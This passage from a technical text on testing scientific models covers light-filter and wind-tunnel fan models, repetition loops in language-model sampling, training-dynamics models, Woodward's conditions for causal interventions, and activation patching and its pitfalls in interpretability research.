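3. Find the constants, from datasheets, separate measurements or a fit to data.
4. Predict the result under a condition that played no part in the fit, and compare it with a measurement.
5. State the range of conditions in which the model holds.

The prediction has to be about a new condition because a model with several adjustable constants can match old data even if its rule is wrong.

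### Light through two filters

The model of the light tunnel needs no rate of change, since light crosses the tunnel almost instantly. A polarizing filter passes light that vibrates along one axis and absorbs light that vibrates across it, so light that has passed the first filter vibrates along that filter's axis. If the second filter's axis is at an angle θ to the first, a fraction cos θ of the wave's amplitude lies along the second axis. Intensity is proportional to amplitude squared, so the second filter passes a fraction cos²θ of the light that reaches it, which is known as Malus' law. The second filter passes 100% of this light at 0°, 25% at 60° and none at 90°.

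The discovery algorithms' trouble with the filters showed that the linear correlation between angle and light intensity is about zero when the angles are spread evenly on both sides of zero. Over another range the correlation can be almost perfect, such as −0.99 for readings at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. Someone who knows the law can replace θ with cos²θ, which makes the relation linear over every range.

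Real filters leak, so Gamella and colleagues use a version with two more constants:

I = I₀ × [(Tₚ − T꜀) × cos²θ + T꜀]

I₀ is the intensity before the filters, Tₚ is the share of light that passes both filters when their axes are aligned, and T꜀ is the share that passes when they are at right angles. The datasheets list Tₚ = 0.29 and T꜀ = 0.02 for red light, and Tₚ = 0.33 and T꜀ = 0.18 for blue. Filters at right angles should therefore pass 7% as much red light as aligned ones, and 55% as much blue. The corrected law thus predicts a dim, bluish light at 90°, where the ideal law predicts darkness.

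Gamella and colleagues fitted a curve of this shape to readings at three lamp brightnesses. It accounted for 93% of the variation with a dim lamp, 97% with a brighter one and 99% at full brightness, where noise matters least. These figures support the shape of the curve, but they come from the same readings used to set its constants.

Different formulas can also fit the same readings closely. Gamella and colleagues gave the full-brightness readings to an algorithm that searches for equations. On simulated data that followed Malus' law with added noise, it had returned the correct equation in every run. On the real readings, they ran it five times from random starting points. The resulting equation depended strongly on the starting point, although all five fitted about equally well. Preferring the squared cosine therefore requires knowledge of the physics of light as well as the readings.

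### Fans and air pressure

The simplest model of a wind-tunnel fan gives its settled speed as the load times 314 radians per second, the maximum speed the manufacturer specifies. The model also needs a minimum speed, because a fan that is switched on never turns very slowly. The manufacturer puts this minimum at a load of about 0.2, but in the experiments it was closer to 0.1.

A second model adds time, so it can describe the fan speeding up:

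J × dω/dt = τ(L) − K × ω²

Here ω is the speed, J is the fan's resistance to being sped up, τ(L) is the motor's torque at load L, and K × ω² is the air drag. Gamella and colleagues estimate J by treating the fan as a solid cylinder, and choose K so that the fan settles at its maximum speed under full load.

The more detailed model is probably less accurate than the simple one at half load. Its torque grows with the cube of the load, so setting dω/dt to zero gives a settled speed proportional to L^1.5. At half load that is 111 radians per second, while the simple model gives 157. The simple model's figure is probably closer because the fans are designed so that speed rises roughly in proportion to load. Comparing the models only at full load would not reveal this difference, because K was set at full load to make them agree there.

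Each detail added to the model of air pressure changes the prediction considerably. Suppose the intake fan runs at full speed and the exhaust fan is off. A fan produces its maximum pressure only when it blows into a closed box, but the first model uses that maximum at all times and predicts a rise of 74.8 pascals. The second model accounts for air escaping from the tunnel and predicts 22.4 pascals with the constants that Gamella and colleagues use. The third also includes the hatch, so it is the only one that can predict the effect of opening it. With the hatch fully open, it predicts 11.2 pascals.

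Gamella and colleagues can't calculate the tunnel's resistance to airflow, so they don't derive that constant from the design. Their models also treat the two fans separately, although each fan changes the other's speed. They compare the models with measurements in plots, and name the missing interaction between the fans as an important source of error in the predicted speeds.

A model with known faults can still be useful if its user allows for them. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses the time-dependent fan model and the hatch model as an imperfect simulator. The task is to infer the hatch position from 50 pressure readings after a burst from the intake fan. For the light tunnel, Gamella later combined a sensor model based on physics and datasheets with a neural network that produces the images.

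### Three maps of a language model

A language model has no datasheet, but every number inside it is available. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes such a model with three *maps*, rules that take a state to the next state.

| Map | State | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Over layers | Residual stream of all tokens, x | xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ) |
| Over training steps | The network's trained constants (its weights), θ | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × ∇L(θₜ) |
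| Over generated tokens | The text so far, s | Draw a token from softmax(z(s)/T) and append it to s |

In the first rule, fₗ is what layer ℓ adds. In the second, L is the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η is the step size. In the third, z(s) is a list of scores called *logits*, one for each possible next token. The *softmax* turns these scores into probabilities, and the *temperature* T controls how much of the probability goes to high scores. Generating one token involves running the whole map over layers, and training slowly changes that map.

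Farid then takes fifteen concepts from the study of dynamics, such as stability and synchronization, and looks for a counterpart in each map. Farid labels each counterpart as proved, measured or conjectured. "Proved" means proved for a mathematical model of the system, which may be much simpler than a trained network. A question mark means Farid found no study.

Attention pulls the lists of numbers that represent tokens toward one another, much as metronomes on a movable board fall into step, and there are proofs that tokens cluster in idealized versions of attention. Farid measured how well the tokens are aligned in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, as the idealized model predicts. In the trained network, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the proofs, though still correct,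 don't describe what the trained network does.

Farid also lists limits of the maps themselves. A network has between 6 and about 100 layers, so results about infinitely many steps don't carry over. The data and the step size change during training, so the rule changes too. Generation only makes the text longer, so it never returns to an earlier state, and a "loop" can only mean that the recent tokens repeat.

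### How a model leaves a repetition loop

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Farid compares this to a particle shaken by random noise in a well. The particle's chance of escaping falls exponentially with the depth of the well divided by the strength of the noise, a relation known as the Arrhenius law.

For a language model we can derive the same law in a few lines. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens: *a* continues the loop and *b* leaves it. Their logits are z_a and z_b, and the gap between them is Δ = z_a − z_b. The softmax gives the probability of leaving as

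p = exp(z_b/T) / [exp(z_a/T) + exp(z_b/T)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_b/T) gives

p = 1 / [1 + exp(Δ/T)]

With a gap of 4, p is about 0.018 at T = 1 and 0.0003 at T = 0.5. If the gap stayed at 4, the model would leave after 56 steps on average at T = 1 and after almost 3,000 at T = 0.5.

When the gap is large compared with the temperature, p is close to exp(−Δ/T). A plot of the logarithm of p against 1/T is then a straight line with slope −Δ, so the gap corresponds to the depth of the well. A real model has tens of thousands of ways out of the loop at each step, and a loop may be 20 tokens long. The chance of completing one more cycle is the product of the probabilities of staying in the loop at each step. At low temperatures, the smallest gap in the cycle has by far the largest effect on this chance.

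The comparison with a particle isn't perfect, since a particle has to climb the side of the well while a language model leaves in one jump. For fixed logits, though, the law follows from the definition of the softmax, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can establish how the gaps change during a loop and how much of the behaviour the smallest gap alone explains.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

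Farid gave 40 short prompts to GPT-2 and to Pythia-160M, one of a family of open models that differ in size. Each model wrote 320 tokens per prompt, always choosing the token with the highest logit, and for each model 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop. As long as a model stays in a loop, its text is known in advance, so the logits from this one run are enough to calculate the chance of leaving the loop at any temperature.

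At low temperatures the logarithm of the escape probability did fall along a straight line. The slope differed from the smallest gap by a median of 6.9% for GPT-2 and 5.7% for Pythia. The slope and the gap come from the same logits, so their agreement mainly confirms that the nearest competitor dominates when the temperature is low. Farid also let the models sample from inside some of the loops. In all 24 comparisons per model, the share of samples still looping was within two standard errors of the calculated share.

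The growth of the gap is more informative. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap was 0.36 in the second cycle of a loop, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At T = 0.5, if only one token leads out of the loop, the chance of leaving at the step with that gap would fall from about one in three in the second cycle to one in 1,400 in the twentieth. As copies of the phrase accumulate in the text, the model assigns a higher probability to the next copy.

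Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the gap grows. If the gap grew in proportion to the number of cycles, then at any temperature above zero the model would have some chance of never leaving the loop. If the gap levels off, the model will eventually leave, though perhaps not within the length of a real text. A curve that levels off fit best for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops, with median final gaps of 4.2 and 3.6 respectively. A logarithmic or straight-line increase fit the other loops better.

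For a gap that has levelled off at Δ∞, Farid derives the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving N cycles:

T½ ≈ Δ∞ / ln(m × N / ln 2)

Here m is the number of equally good ways out per cycle. In GPT-2 this temperature falls from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. The figures for long texts assume the last recorded cycle repeats unchanged. The formula reproduces the decline to within 0.009 for N ≥ 4, but only with a fitted Δ∞ of 7.0, well above the measured gap of 4.2. Farid attributes this to the many tokens besides the nearest competitor that offer a way out at temperatures near 0.5. The formula therefore gives the right dependence on length, but its constants no longer have their original physical meaning.

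A test on freely generated text depends less on these calculations. Farid sampled 120 texts of 200 tokens at each temperature. At T = 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's texts and 74% of Pythia's ended in a loop. The shares fell to 27% and 48% at 0.5 and to at most 6% at 0.7, and there were no loops at 0.9 or above. The final gap also rose with model size, from a median of 3.0 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia to 4.8 in the one-billion-parameter Pythia, and larger models needed higher temperatures to leave a loop.

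### Removing the loops without improving the text

If the temperature and the gap determine when a model leaves a loop, we might expect to stop repetition by adjusting the temperature. Farid used GPT-2 to test three controllers based on this account. Text counted as coherent if it was no more repetitive than nearly all human passages and no harder for a second language model to predict than most of them. At the best fixed temperature, 0.8, GPT-2 produced coherent text 82% of the time.

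The first controller raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. Starting from T = 0.3, it cut the share of looping texts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The second deleted the text back to the start of the loop, banned the token that began it and sampled again. At T = 0.5 it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. The third adjusted the temperature continuously in response to repetition and surprise. It found the right range of temperatures by itself, and its share of coherent texts ranged from 21% to 83%. The 83% figure includes three prompts Farid had used to tune the controller. Without them it is 82%, the same as the best fixed temperature.

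The first two controllers largely did what the theory predicted, but the text was still bad. The escape law gives the chance of leaving an exact loop, but it has no variable for what the model writes afterwards. A model can leave one loop and immediately start repeating a slightly different version of the same sentence. Also, even if the theory correctly predicts an effect of temperature, changing something else may work better.

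Farid argues that the trap is stored in the text, while the controllers act on the randomness of sampling. This explanation fits the first controller well, because the repeated phrases remain in the text after the model escapes, but it fits the second less well, because that controller deletes the loop. Either the remaining text or the low temperature is enough to start new repetition, but the experiment doesn't show which.

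Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, start from the same product of staying probabilities but change the gap. They first consider *top-p* sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 and discards the rest. If the loop token alone reaches the threshold, the model cannot leave the loop. A penalty of size d on the loop token reduces the gap to Δ − d. The gap can outgrow a penalty that has a maximum, but if the penalty keeps growing after the gap has levelled off, the loop must end.

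This analysis identified a fault in DRY, a widely used penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage. To protect formatting, DRY restarts its length count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. The penalty is therefore capped in loops where these characters are close together, as in lists and data files. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into repeated sentences. Of the loops that were inescapable under top-p alone, 61% remained inescapable under DRY with six tokens between colons, but only 0.2% did with eight. In freely generated text, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between such characters.

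They then added a penalty that triples each time the same continuation recurs. In 1,800 texts from five models, the number with loops fell from 167 under DRY to 34, and the number that looped until the length limit fell from 150 to zero. But when users asked for exact repetition, the models completed about 10% of the requests under DRY, with or without the new penalty, compared with over 90% without either. The benefit also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B produced 73% of the list items requested, compared with 47% under plain sampling at T = 1, while Qwen3-4B produced 38%, compared with 40% under plain sampling.

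A third option is to edit the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes a method that does this when it detects a persistent loop. The method removes the repeated ending and keeps only selected parts of what came before. Farid calls editing the cache a natural next step for GPT-2.

### Physical models of training

Researchers have also tested physical models of the map over training steps. The traditional model treats training as an object sliding slowly downhill on the loss, with the equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This *gradient flow* is accurate if the steps are small enough. In a bowl-shaped valley with curvature λ, each training step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the steps overshoot the bottom but get closer to it. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step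 ends farther away. The steps start to diverge when λ exceeds 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

In real networks, the largest curvature often rises to this limit and stays near it while the loss keeps falling, a regime called the *edge of stability*. Gradient flow has no steps to overshoot, so it predicts that the curvature keeps rising. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) derived an equation for the path averaged over the oscillations. They report that it predicts the long-term course of training in typical networks with high numerical accuracy.

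Two newer models clarify where this equation holds. When training first reaches the edge, the curvature overshoots the limit and oscillates before it settles, but the central flow holds it at the limit. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, so that the size lags behind the curvature. This approximately reproduces the overshoot and the fading oscillation. *Rod Flow* (2026) compares another model with the central flow only after training has settled at the edge. That model was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network, a type often used for images, and somewhat less accurate on a simple layered network and a transformer.

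A different kind of model did suggest a useful change to training. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) study how much each layer contributes to sorting inputs into categories. They represent the layers as a row of springs joined by sliding blocks. The stretch of a spring stands for how much its layer separates the categories, friction stands for the network's nonlinearity, and random shaking stands for noise in training.

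Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. With friction but no shaking, each spring stretches more than the one before it by a fixed amount, the friction divided by the stiffness. If four springs share a total stretch of 4 and this amount is 0.2, they stretch by 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, so the later layers contribute more than the earlier ones. Shaking reduces the effective friction and evens out the stretches. If friction is stronger in the backward direction, enough shaking makes the earlier springs stretch more than the later ones.

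The springs reproduce the patterns that Shi and colleagues measured in networks with different amounts of noise and nonlinearity. This match is only modest evidence, because they needed the unequal friction to match the patterns at high noise. The networks that shared the work evenly among their layers also had the best accuracy on new data, so Shi and colleagues took a convolutional network in which the later layers did more of the work than the earlier ones and trained it with more noise. As predicted, the work became more even and the accuracy improved. They limit the theory to networks whose inner layers are alike, and a network with several kinds of layer would need a new mechanical model.

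## Deciding whether a manipulation counts as an intervention

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the added noise could have improved the network's accuracy in ways other than making the layers share the work more evenly. To learn how X affects Y, an experimenter has to change X in a way that can affect Y only through X.

### Four conditions

The philosopher James Woodward makes this requirement precise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Woodward defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular outcome Y, and sets four conditions on the manipulation I that changes X:

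1. *I alone determines X.* An operator who adds 10% to whatever speed the fan controller chooses breaks this condition, because load still influences the fan.
2. *I doesn't affect Y except through X.* Woodward's example of a failure is a drug that does nothing, given in a way that helps patients recover through the placebo effect. Similarly, if the operator has to restart the server to change the fan setting, the restart may reduce errors by clearing the memory.
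3. *Nothing that affects Y by another route causes I.* Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and then moves the barometer's dial to match, the dial will still predict storms, although it doesn't cause them.
4. *The other causes of Y keep their values, except those that lie between X and Y.* This fails if the operator forces the fan to run fast in the same week that a software update changes the error rate.

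Choosing the setting at random, as the computer in the causal chambers did, ensures that nothing else influences the choice. Over many repetitions, it also balances the other causes of Y. Randomizing doesn't help with the second condition, since a restart at a random time still clears the memory.

None of the conditions for an intervention depends on whether a person makes the change. A fault that stops a fan at a random moment can be an intervention, while the experimenter who sets the dial to match the air pressure doesn't intervene, even though they act freely.

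### Forcing a variable or shifting its mechanism

The first condition describes *forcing*, which we have written as do(F = fast). An experimenter can also *shift* a mechanism by changing a variable's rule without cutting the variable off from its causes. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, call an intervention perfect if the new rule ignores the variable's direct causes. Setting the fan's speed by coin toss is therefore a perfect intervention, although it doesn't fix the fan at one speed.

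Suppose the operator reprograms the controller to run the fan fast in half of the low-load minutes, up from a tenth, and leaves the rule for high load alone. The new rule lowers the server's overall error rate from 12.9% to 12.5%. But errors are still more common in fast-fan minutes (13.6%) than in slow-fan minutes (10.0%), because load still affects the fan. After a shift like this, the operator has to compare error rates under the old and new rules, and can't learn the fan's effect by comparing fast and slow minutes.

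A manipulation can also change several variables at once. Suppose new firmware speeds up the fan and slows down the processor. If the model includes both speeds, it can predict their joint effect on errors, but the experiment can't separate the fan's effect from the processor's. If the model leaves out processor speed, treating the firmware as an intervention on the fan violates the second condition.

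### Setting a total

Sometimes it isn't clear what a manipulation changes, even when everyone agrees on the name of the variable. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use an invented example in which total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

| LDL | HDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
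| Low | High | Medium | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting the total to medium leads to a 10% or an 80% chance of heart disease, depending on which kind is high. Neither figure matches the 61% rate observed among people with a medium total in the population that Spirtes and Scheines describe.

Researchers couldn't tell from a single randomized trial that its result depended on the drug used. The result would be 10% with a drug that produces high HDL and low LDL, and 80% with a drug that does the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines say that without more information, the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects.

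The ambiguity disappears if heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease is 30% for both ways of reaching a medium total. But another disease depends on HDL alone, with a probability of 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low. The same manipulation of the total therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but an ambiguous effect on the other disease.

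Allowing for hidden parts also reduces what we can learn from data. With four measured variables, there are 12 questions about whether changing one affects another. In the first version of the example, we can answer six of them from the data if every manipulation is unambiguous, but only two if some may be ambiguous.

Total memory use on a server has the same problem. Suppose a cache of recent answers uses 8 GB and a backup job uses 4 GB, for a total of 12 GB. An operator can reduce the total to 8 GB by halving the cache, which slows the server because more requests go to the database. Stopping the backup job also reduces the total to 8 GB, but may speed the server up. Leaving the cache and the backup job out of the graph doesn't help, because the operator still has to change one of them to reduce the total.

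We can set some totals without specifying how the parts that make them up change. For example, later components of a transformer read only the running sum in the residual stream, so if we set the stream to the same values at every token, the output is the same no matter which contributions changed to produce those values.

### When no result can refute the model

Suppose an operator wrongly believes that fan speed drives load. This belief is consistent with the log, and it leads the operator to expect load to be high 90% of the time under do(F = fast). A colleague forces the fan to run fast and finds that load is high only 50% of the time. The operator replies that the colleague must have disturbed the load too, because a clean intervention on the fan would have left the link from fan to load intact. The colleague then forces the fan to run fast and also sends the server extra traffic, so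 that load is high 90% of the time, and the operator accepts this as a clean intervention on the fan.

By the operator's standard, an action counts as do(F = fast) if it makes the fan fast, leaves every other variable following its rule in the model, and adds no dependencies that the graph rules out. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets this standard exactly when its results match the model's prediction. Under this standard, any causal Bayes net that fits the ordinary log will pass every experiment, including a net with its arrows reversed.

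The circularity is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that we might want a standard to meet:

1. If an action's results match those of an intervention in the model, the action counts as that intervention.
2. One action can't count as two interventions that predict different results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
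4. An action that creates dependencies the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Their impossibility result is that any standard that meets all four requirements is the circular one. If an action counts as do(F = fast), its results fit the graph by requirement 4, so some intervention in the model reproduces them exactly, even if it has to change every variable at once. If we add that intervention to the list, the action counts as the added intervention by requirement 1 and still counts as do(F = fast) by requirement 3. The model must then predict the same results for both interventions, by requirement 2. Its prediction for do(F = fast) therefore matched what happened exactly, and no action that counts as an intervention can contradict the model.

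A modeller who wants the model to be testable has to drop at least one requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues work out five options:

| Requirement dropped | What counts as an intervention | What can refute the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only perfect interventions | An action that forces one variable and shifts the rule for another |
| 2 | Any action that sets the named variable as intended, even if it changes the rules for others | An action that changes several variables at once |
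| 3 | An exact match or, failing that, the first candidate in a fixed ranking | An action whose first candidate predicts the wrong result |
| 4 | An action that leaves the other rules alone, even if it adds dependencies | An added dependency, if the graph omits at least one arrow |
| 1 and 2 | Only the simplest action that sets the named variable as intended | A wrong prediction about that action |

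If the operator drops requirement 2, the colleague's first test counts as an intervention. The fan ran fast, so the action was do(F = fast), and the 50% figure refutes the model. But dropping the requirement also lets clumsy experiments refute good models. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a set of actions that each change two variables in a coordinated way, so that the correct model fails and the model with the arrow reversed passes every test.

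A less strict rule counts only the simplest action as an intervention. In a study of how smoking affects the heart, this rule excludes participants who also take up exercise to compensate, since taking up smoking alone is simpler. But someone has to decide which actions are simple.

When a variable is a total that can be changed in different ways, someone defending a bad model can explain away experiments that contradict it. In a version of the cholesterol example by Jørgensen and colleagues, one more unit of LDL raises a measure of heart disease by 2, and one more unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model that includes only total cholesterol, fitted to ordinary data, predicts a rise of 0.5 per unit of total cholesterol. If an experimenter raises LDL by one unit and finds a rise of 2, the defender can say that the treatment must also have affected the heart directly. The defender can then accept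 as interventions only treatments that raise LDL and HDL by half a unit each, which produce a rise of exactly 0.5.

In practice, someone can check Woodward's conditions without knowing whether X affects Y, as long as they know how the manipulation works and what else affects Y. The colleague can trace the fan command to the motor and confirm that it doesn't change the traffic before looking at the load. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise suggest that experimental protocols and background knowledge often implicitly restrict which actions count as interventions. An experiment can therefore refute a causal model only given assumptions about what counts as an intervention.

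### Copying an activation from one run to another

These assumptions are easier to check in a neural network, because a program can overwrite one activation and leave everything else alone until the computation continues. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts, in four steps:

1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The network answers "Paris".
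2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The network answers "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token position, replace the activation with the one saved from the source run.
4. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris".

Researchers usually repeat this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. They often score a patch by dividing the change it causes by the difference between the two unpatched runs. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 4 in the source run, −4 in the target run and 2 after the patch. The patch recovers (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75% of the difference. Barez and colleagues warn that this score can fall below 0 or rise far above 1, especially when the two unpatched runs hardly differ.

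The patch meets Woodward's conditions for the activation as a whole. But the activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it may carry everything that distinguishes the two landmarks, including the city, the country, the local language and the type of building. If the answer changes to "Paris", we know that something in the activation can cause this, but not which part. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists patching correlated variables together as one of the method's main risks. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because other components may compensate for the patch.

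### Patching along a learned direction

To change only the city, a researcher has to find where the activation stores it. Networks often spread one piece of information over many numbers, so the city may not be in any single one. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which looks for a new coordinate system in which one or a few coordinates hold the variable of interest.

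Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the patch as

ĥ = W⁻¹ [(I − D) W h_target + D W h_source]

Here h_target and h_source are the activations from the two runs, and W is a matrix that converts an activation to the new coordinates. D is a diagonal matrix with ones at the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The formula converts both activations, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the others from the target, and converts the result back.

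For example, suppose the activation has two numbers, and the new coordinates are their sum and their difference. The target (1, 3) has sum 4 and difference −2. The source (7, 3) has sum 10 and difference 4. Copying only the sum from the source to the target gives sum 10 and difference −2, which converts back to (4, 6). Changing one variable has therefore changed both numbers in the activation.

To find W, the researcher writes a simple program that represents a hypothesis about the network. The program determines what the answer should be if one variable took its value from the source. The researcher keeps the network fixed and adjusts W so that patched runs give this answer as often as possible. The share of correct answers on new pairs of inputs is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Any W that produces the right answers scores well, even if it does so in a way the network never uses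 on ordinary inputs.

### States the network never reaches by itself

A patch combines parts of two valid activations, but the combination may not be valid. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circle. Suppose every natural activation has two coordinates and lies within a circle of radius 10 around the origin. The source (10, 0) and the target (0, 10) are both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives (10, 10), which is outside the circle because it is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 from the centre.

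Some patches stay inside the circle. For example, patching (6, 0) and (0, 6) gives (6, 6), which is 8.5 from the origin. But if we patch enough pairs, some results will land outside. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that always contains the results is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

A gas can't end up in an impossible combination like this. If we took the pressure of a gas from one state and its volume from another, the pair would usually violate the gas law for the given temperature. In a network, however, the next layer computes with whatever numbers it receives.

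Grant and colleagues checked whether this happens with three methods that researchers use on language models. *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between activations for two kinds of input. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks an activation into features and rebuilds it from them, and researchers can replace the original with the rebuilt version. The third method was a version of DAS.

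They compared natural and altered activations by earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that the points in one cloud have to move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than a baseline that compared natural activations with each other. They plotted mean-difference patching in Llama-3-8B at the layer with the smallest distance, and the natural and altered activations still differed there. They caution that this doesn't make the methods invalid or the conclusions drawn from them wrong.

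### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. Suppose the next layer's output depends only on the sum of two numbers. Changing them from (4, 6) to (9, 1) has no effect on that layer, even if (9, 1) never occurs naturally. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim that the patch is meant to support. In this example, a claim about what the layer does with each number separately could still be wrong.

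Departures are harmful when they activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after a patch. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network classifies an input as A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero, and as B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs, and the patch adds the average difference between A and B to each B activation.

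| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch makes the network classify both B inputs as A. For the first input, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which plays no part in how the network classifies a natural A. A researcher who looked only at the classification would count the patch as a success.

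The damage can also go unnoticed. In an extension of the example, the network has a third class, C, and receives a signal from the context. When this signal is weak, the network still classifies the patched input as A. When the signal is between 0.75 and 1, the network classifies the patched input as C, although it classifies no natural input as C at those values.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for W. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the combination of variable values the patch is meant to produce. The penalty grows with the distance between this average and the patched activation. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

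They also tested a modified penalty on an artificial task with ten classes. Replacing the usual training goal with this penalty cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either one. The penalty also improved accuracy when they applied the learned coordinates to classes left out of the search. Across 30 searches, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on these classes. However, the searches had different training goals, which may have affected the accuracy independently of distance.

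The penalty reduces all departures, harmful or not, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. An average of natural activations may not be a safe target either. In the three-unit network, the average of the two A activations gives a sum of zero, so the network classifies it as B.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Concern about hidden pathways in this kind of patching goes back to 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an *interpretability illusion*. The illusion arises when the learned direction combines a direction that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with another that could affect the output but never varies.

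Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, and raising it to 1 would make the network answer "Paris". The network normally gets its answer from somewhere else. We patch the Rome activation (−1, 0) with the Paris activation (1, 0) along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together. The result is (0, 1), and the network answers "Paris". The patch changes the answer by raising the second number, which no natural input does, yet it can make it look as if we have found where the network stores the city.

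Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied by disputing how common such cases are in practice. This is hard to settle because nobody knows which successful patches in a real network use the normal mechanism. So Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches depended on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million patches on tasks such as changing whether a sentence about a king continues with "he" or "she".

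Searches often found the planted pathways. On the he-or-she task, when these pathways detectably changed the activity of individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

Measuring a patched activation's distance from natural ones didn't reliably identify patches that succeeded by the wrong route. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the he-or-she task, and never above 0.62 on any task. The wrong-route patches were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

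Liu and Chen did better by looking at what happens after the patch. They limited each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons left their natural range. When each neuron stayed in its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version raised most of these scores, but it still scored close to chance on the he-or-she task in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

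The results for models without planted pathways partly support Wu and colleagues. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful patches on a grammar task did, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the direction that carries the real information. These figures may be too low, because the test doesn't detect unnatural combinations of values that are each within their natural range.

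### Checks before trusting a patch

No single check rules out every problem, but several are cheap:

1. *Fix the test in advance.* Write down the prompts, the site, the score and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Otherwise it is easy to dismiss an unwelcome result as a bad patch.
2. *Patch an activation with its own value.* The output should stay the same. If it changes, the code is altering something else.
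3. *Patch other places.* Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with random sets of components of the same size. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two neighbouring token positions in the model Gemma 3. Patching moved activations away from their original values by similar amounts at both, but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a hidden pathway at one position is still possible.
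4. *Measure behaviour that should stay the same.* If a patch meant to change the city also changes the answers to arithmetic questions, it isn't specific to the city.
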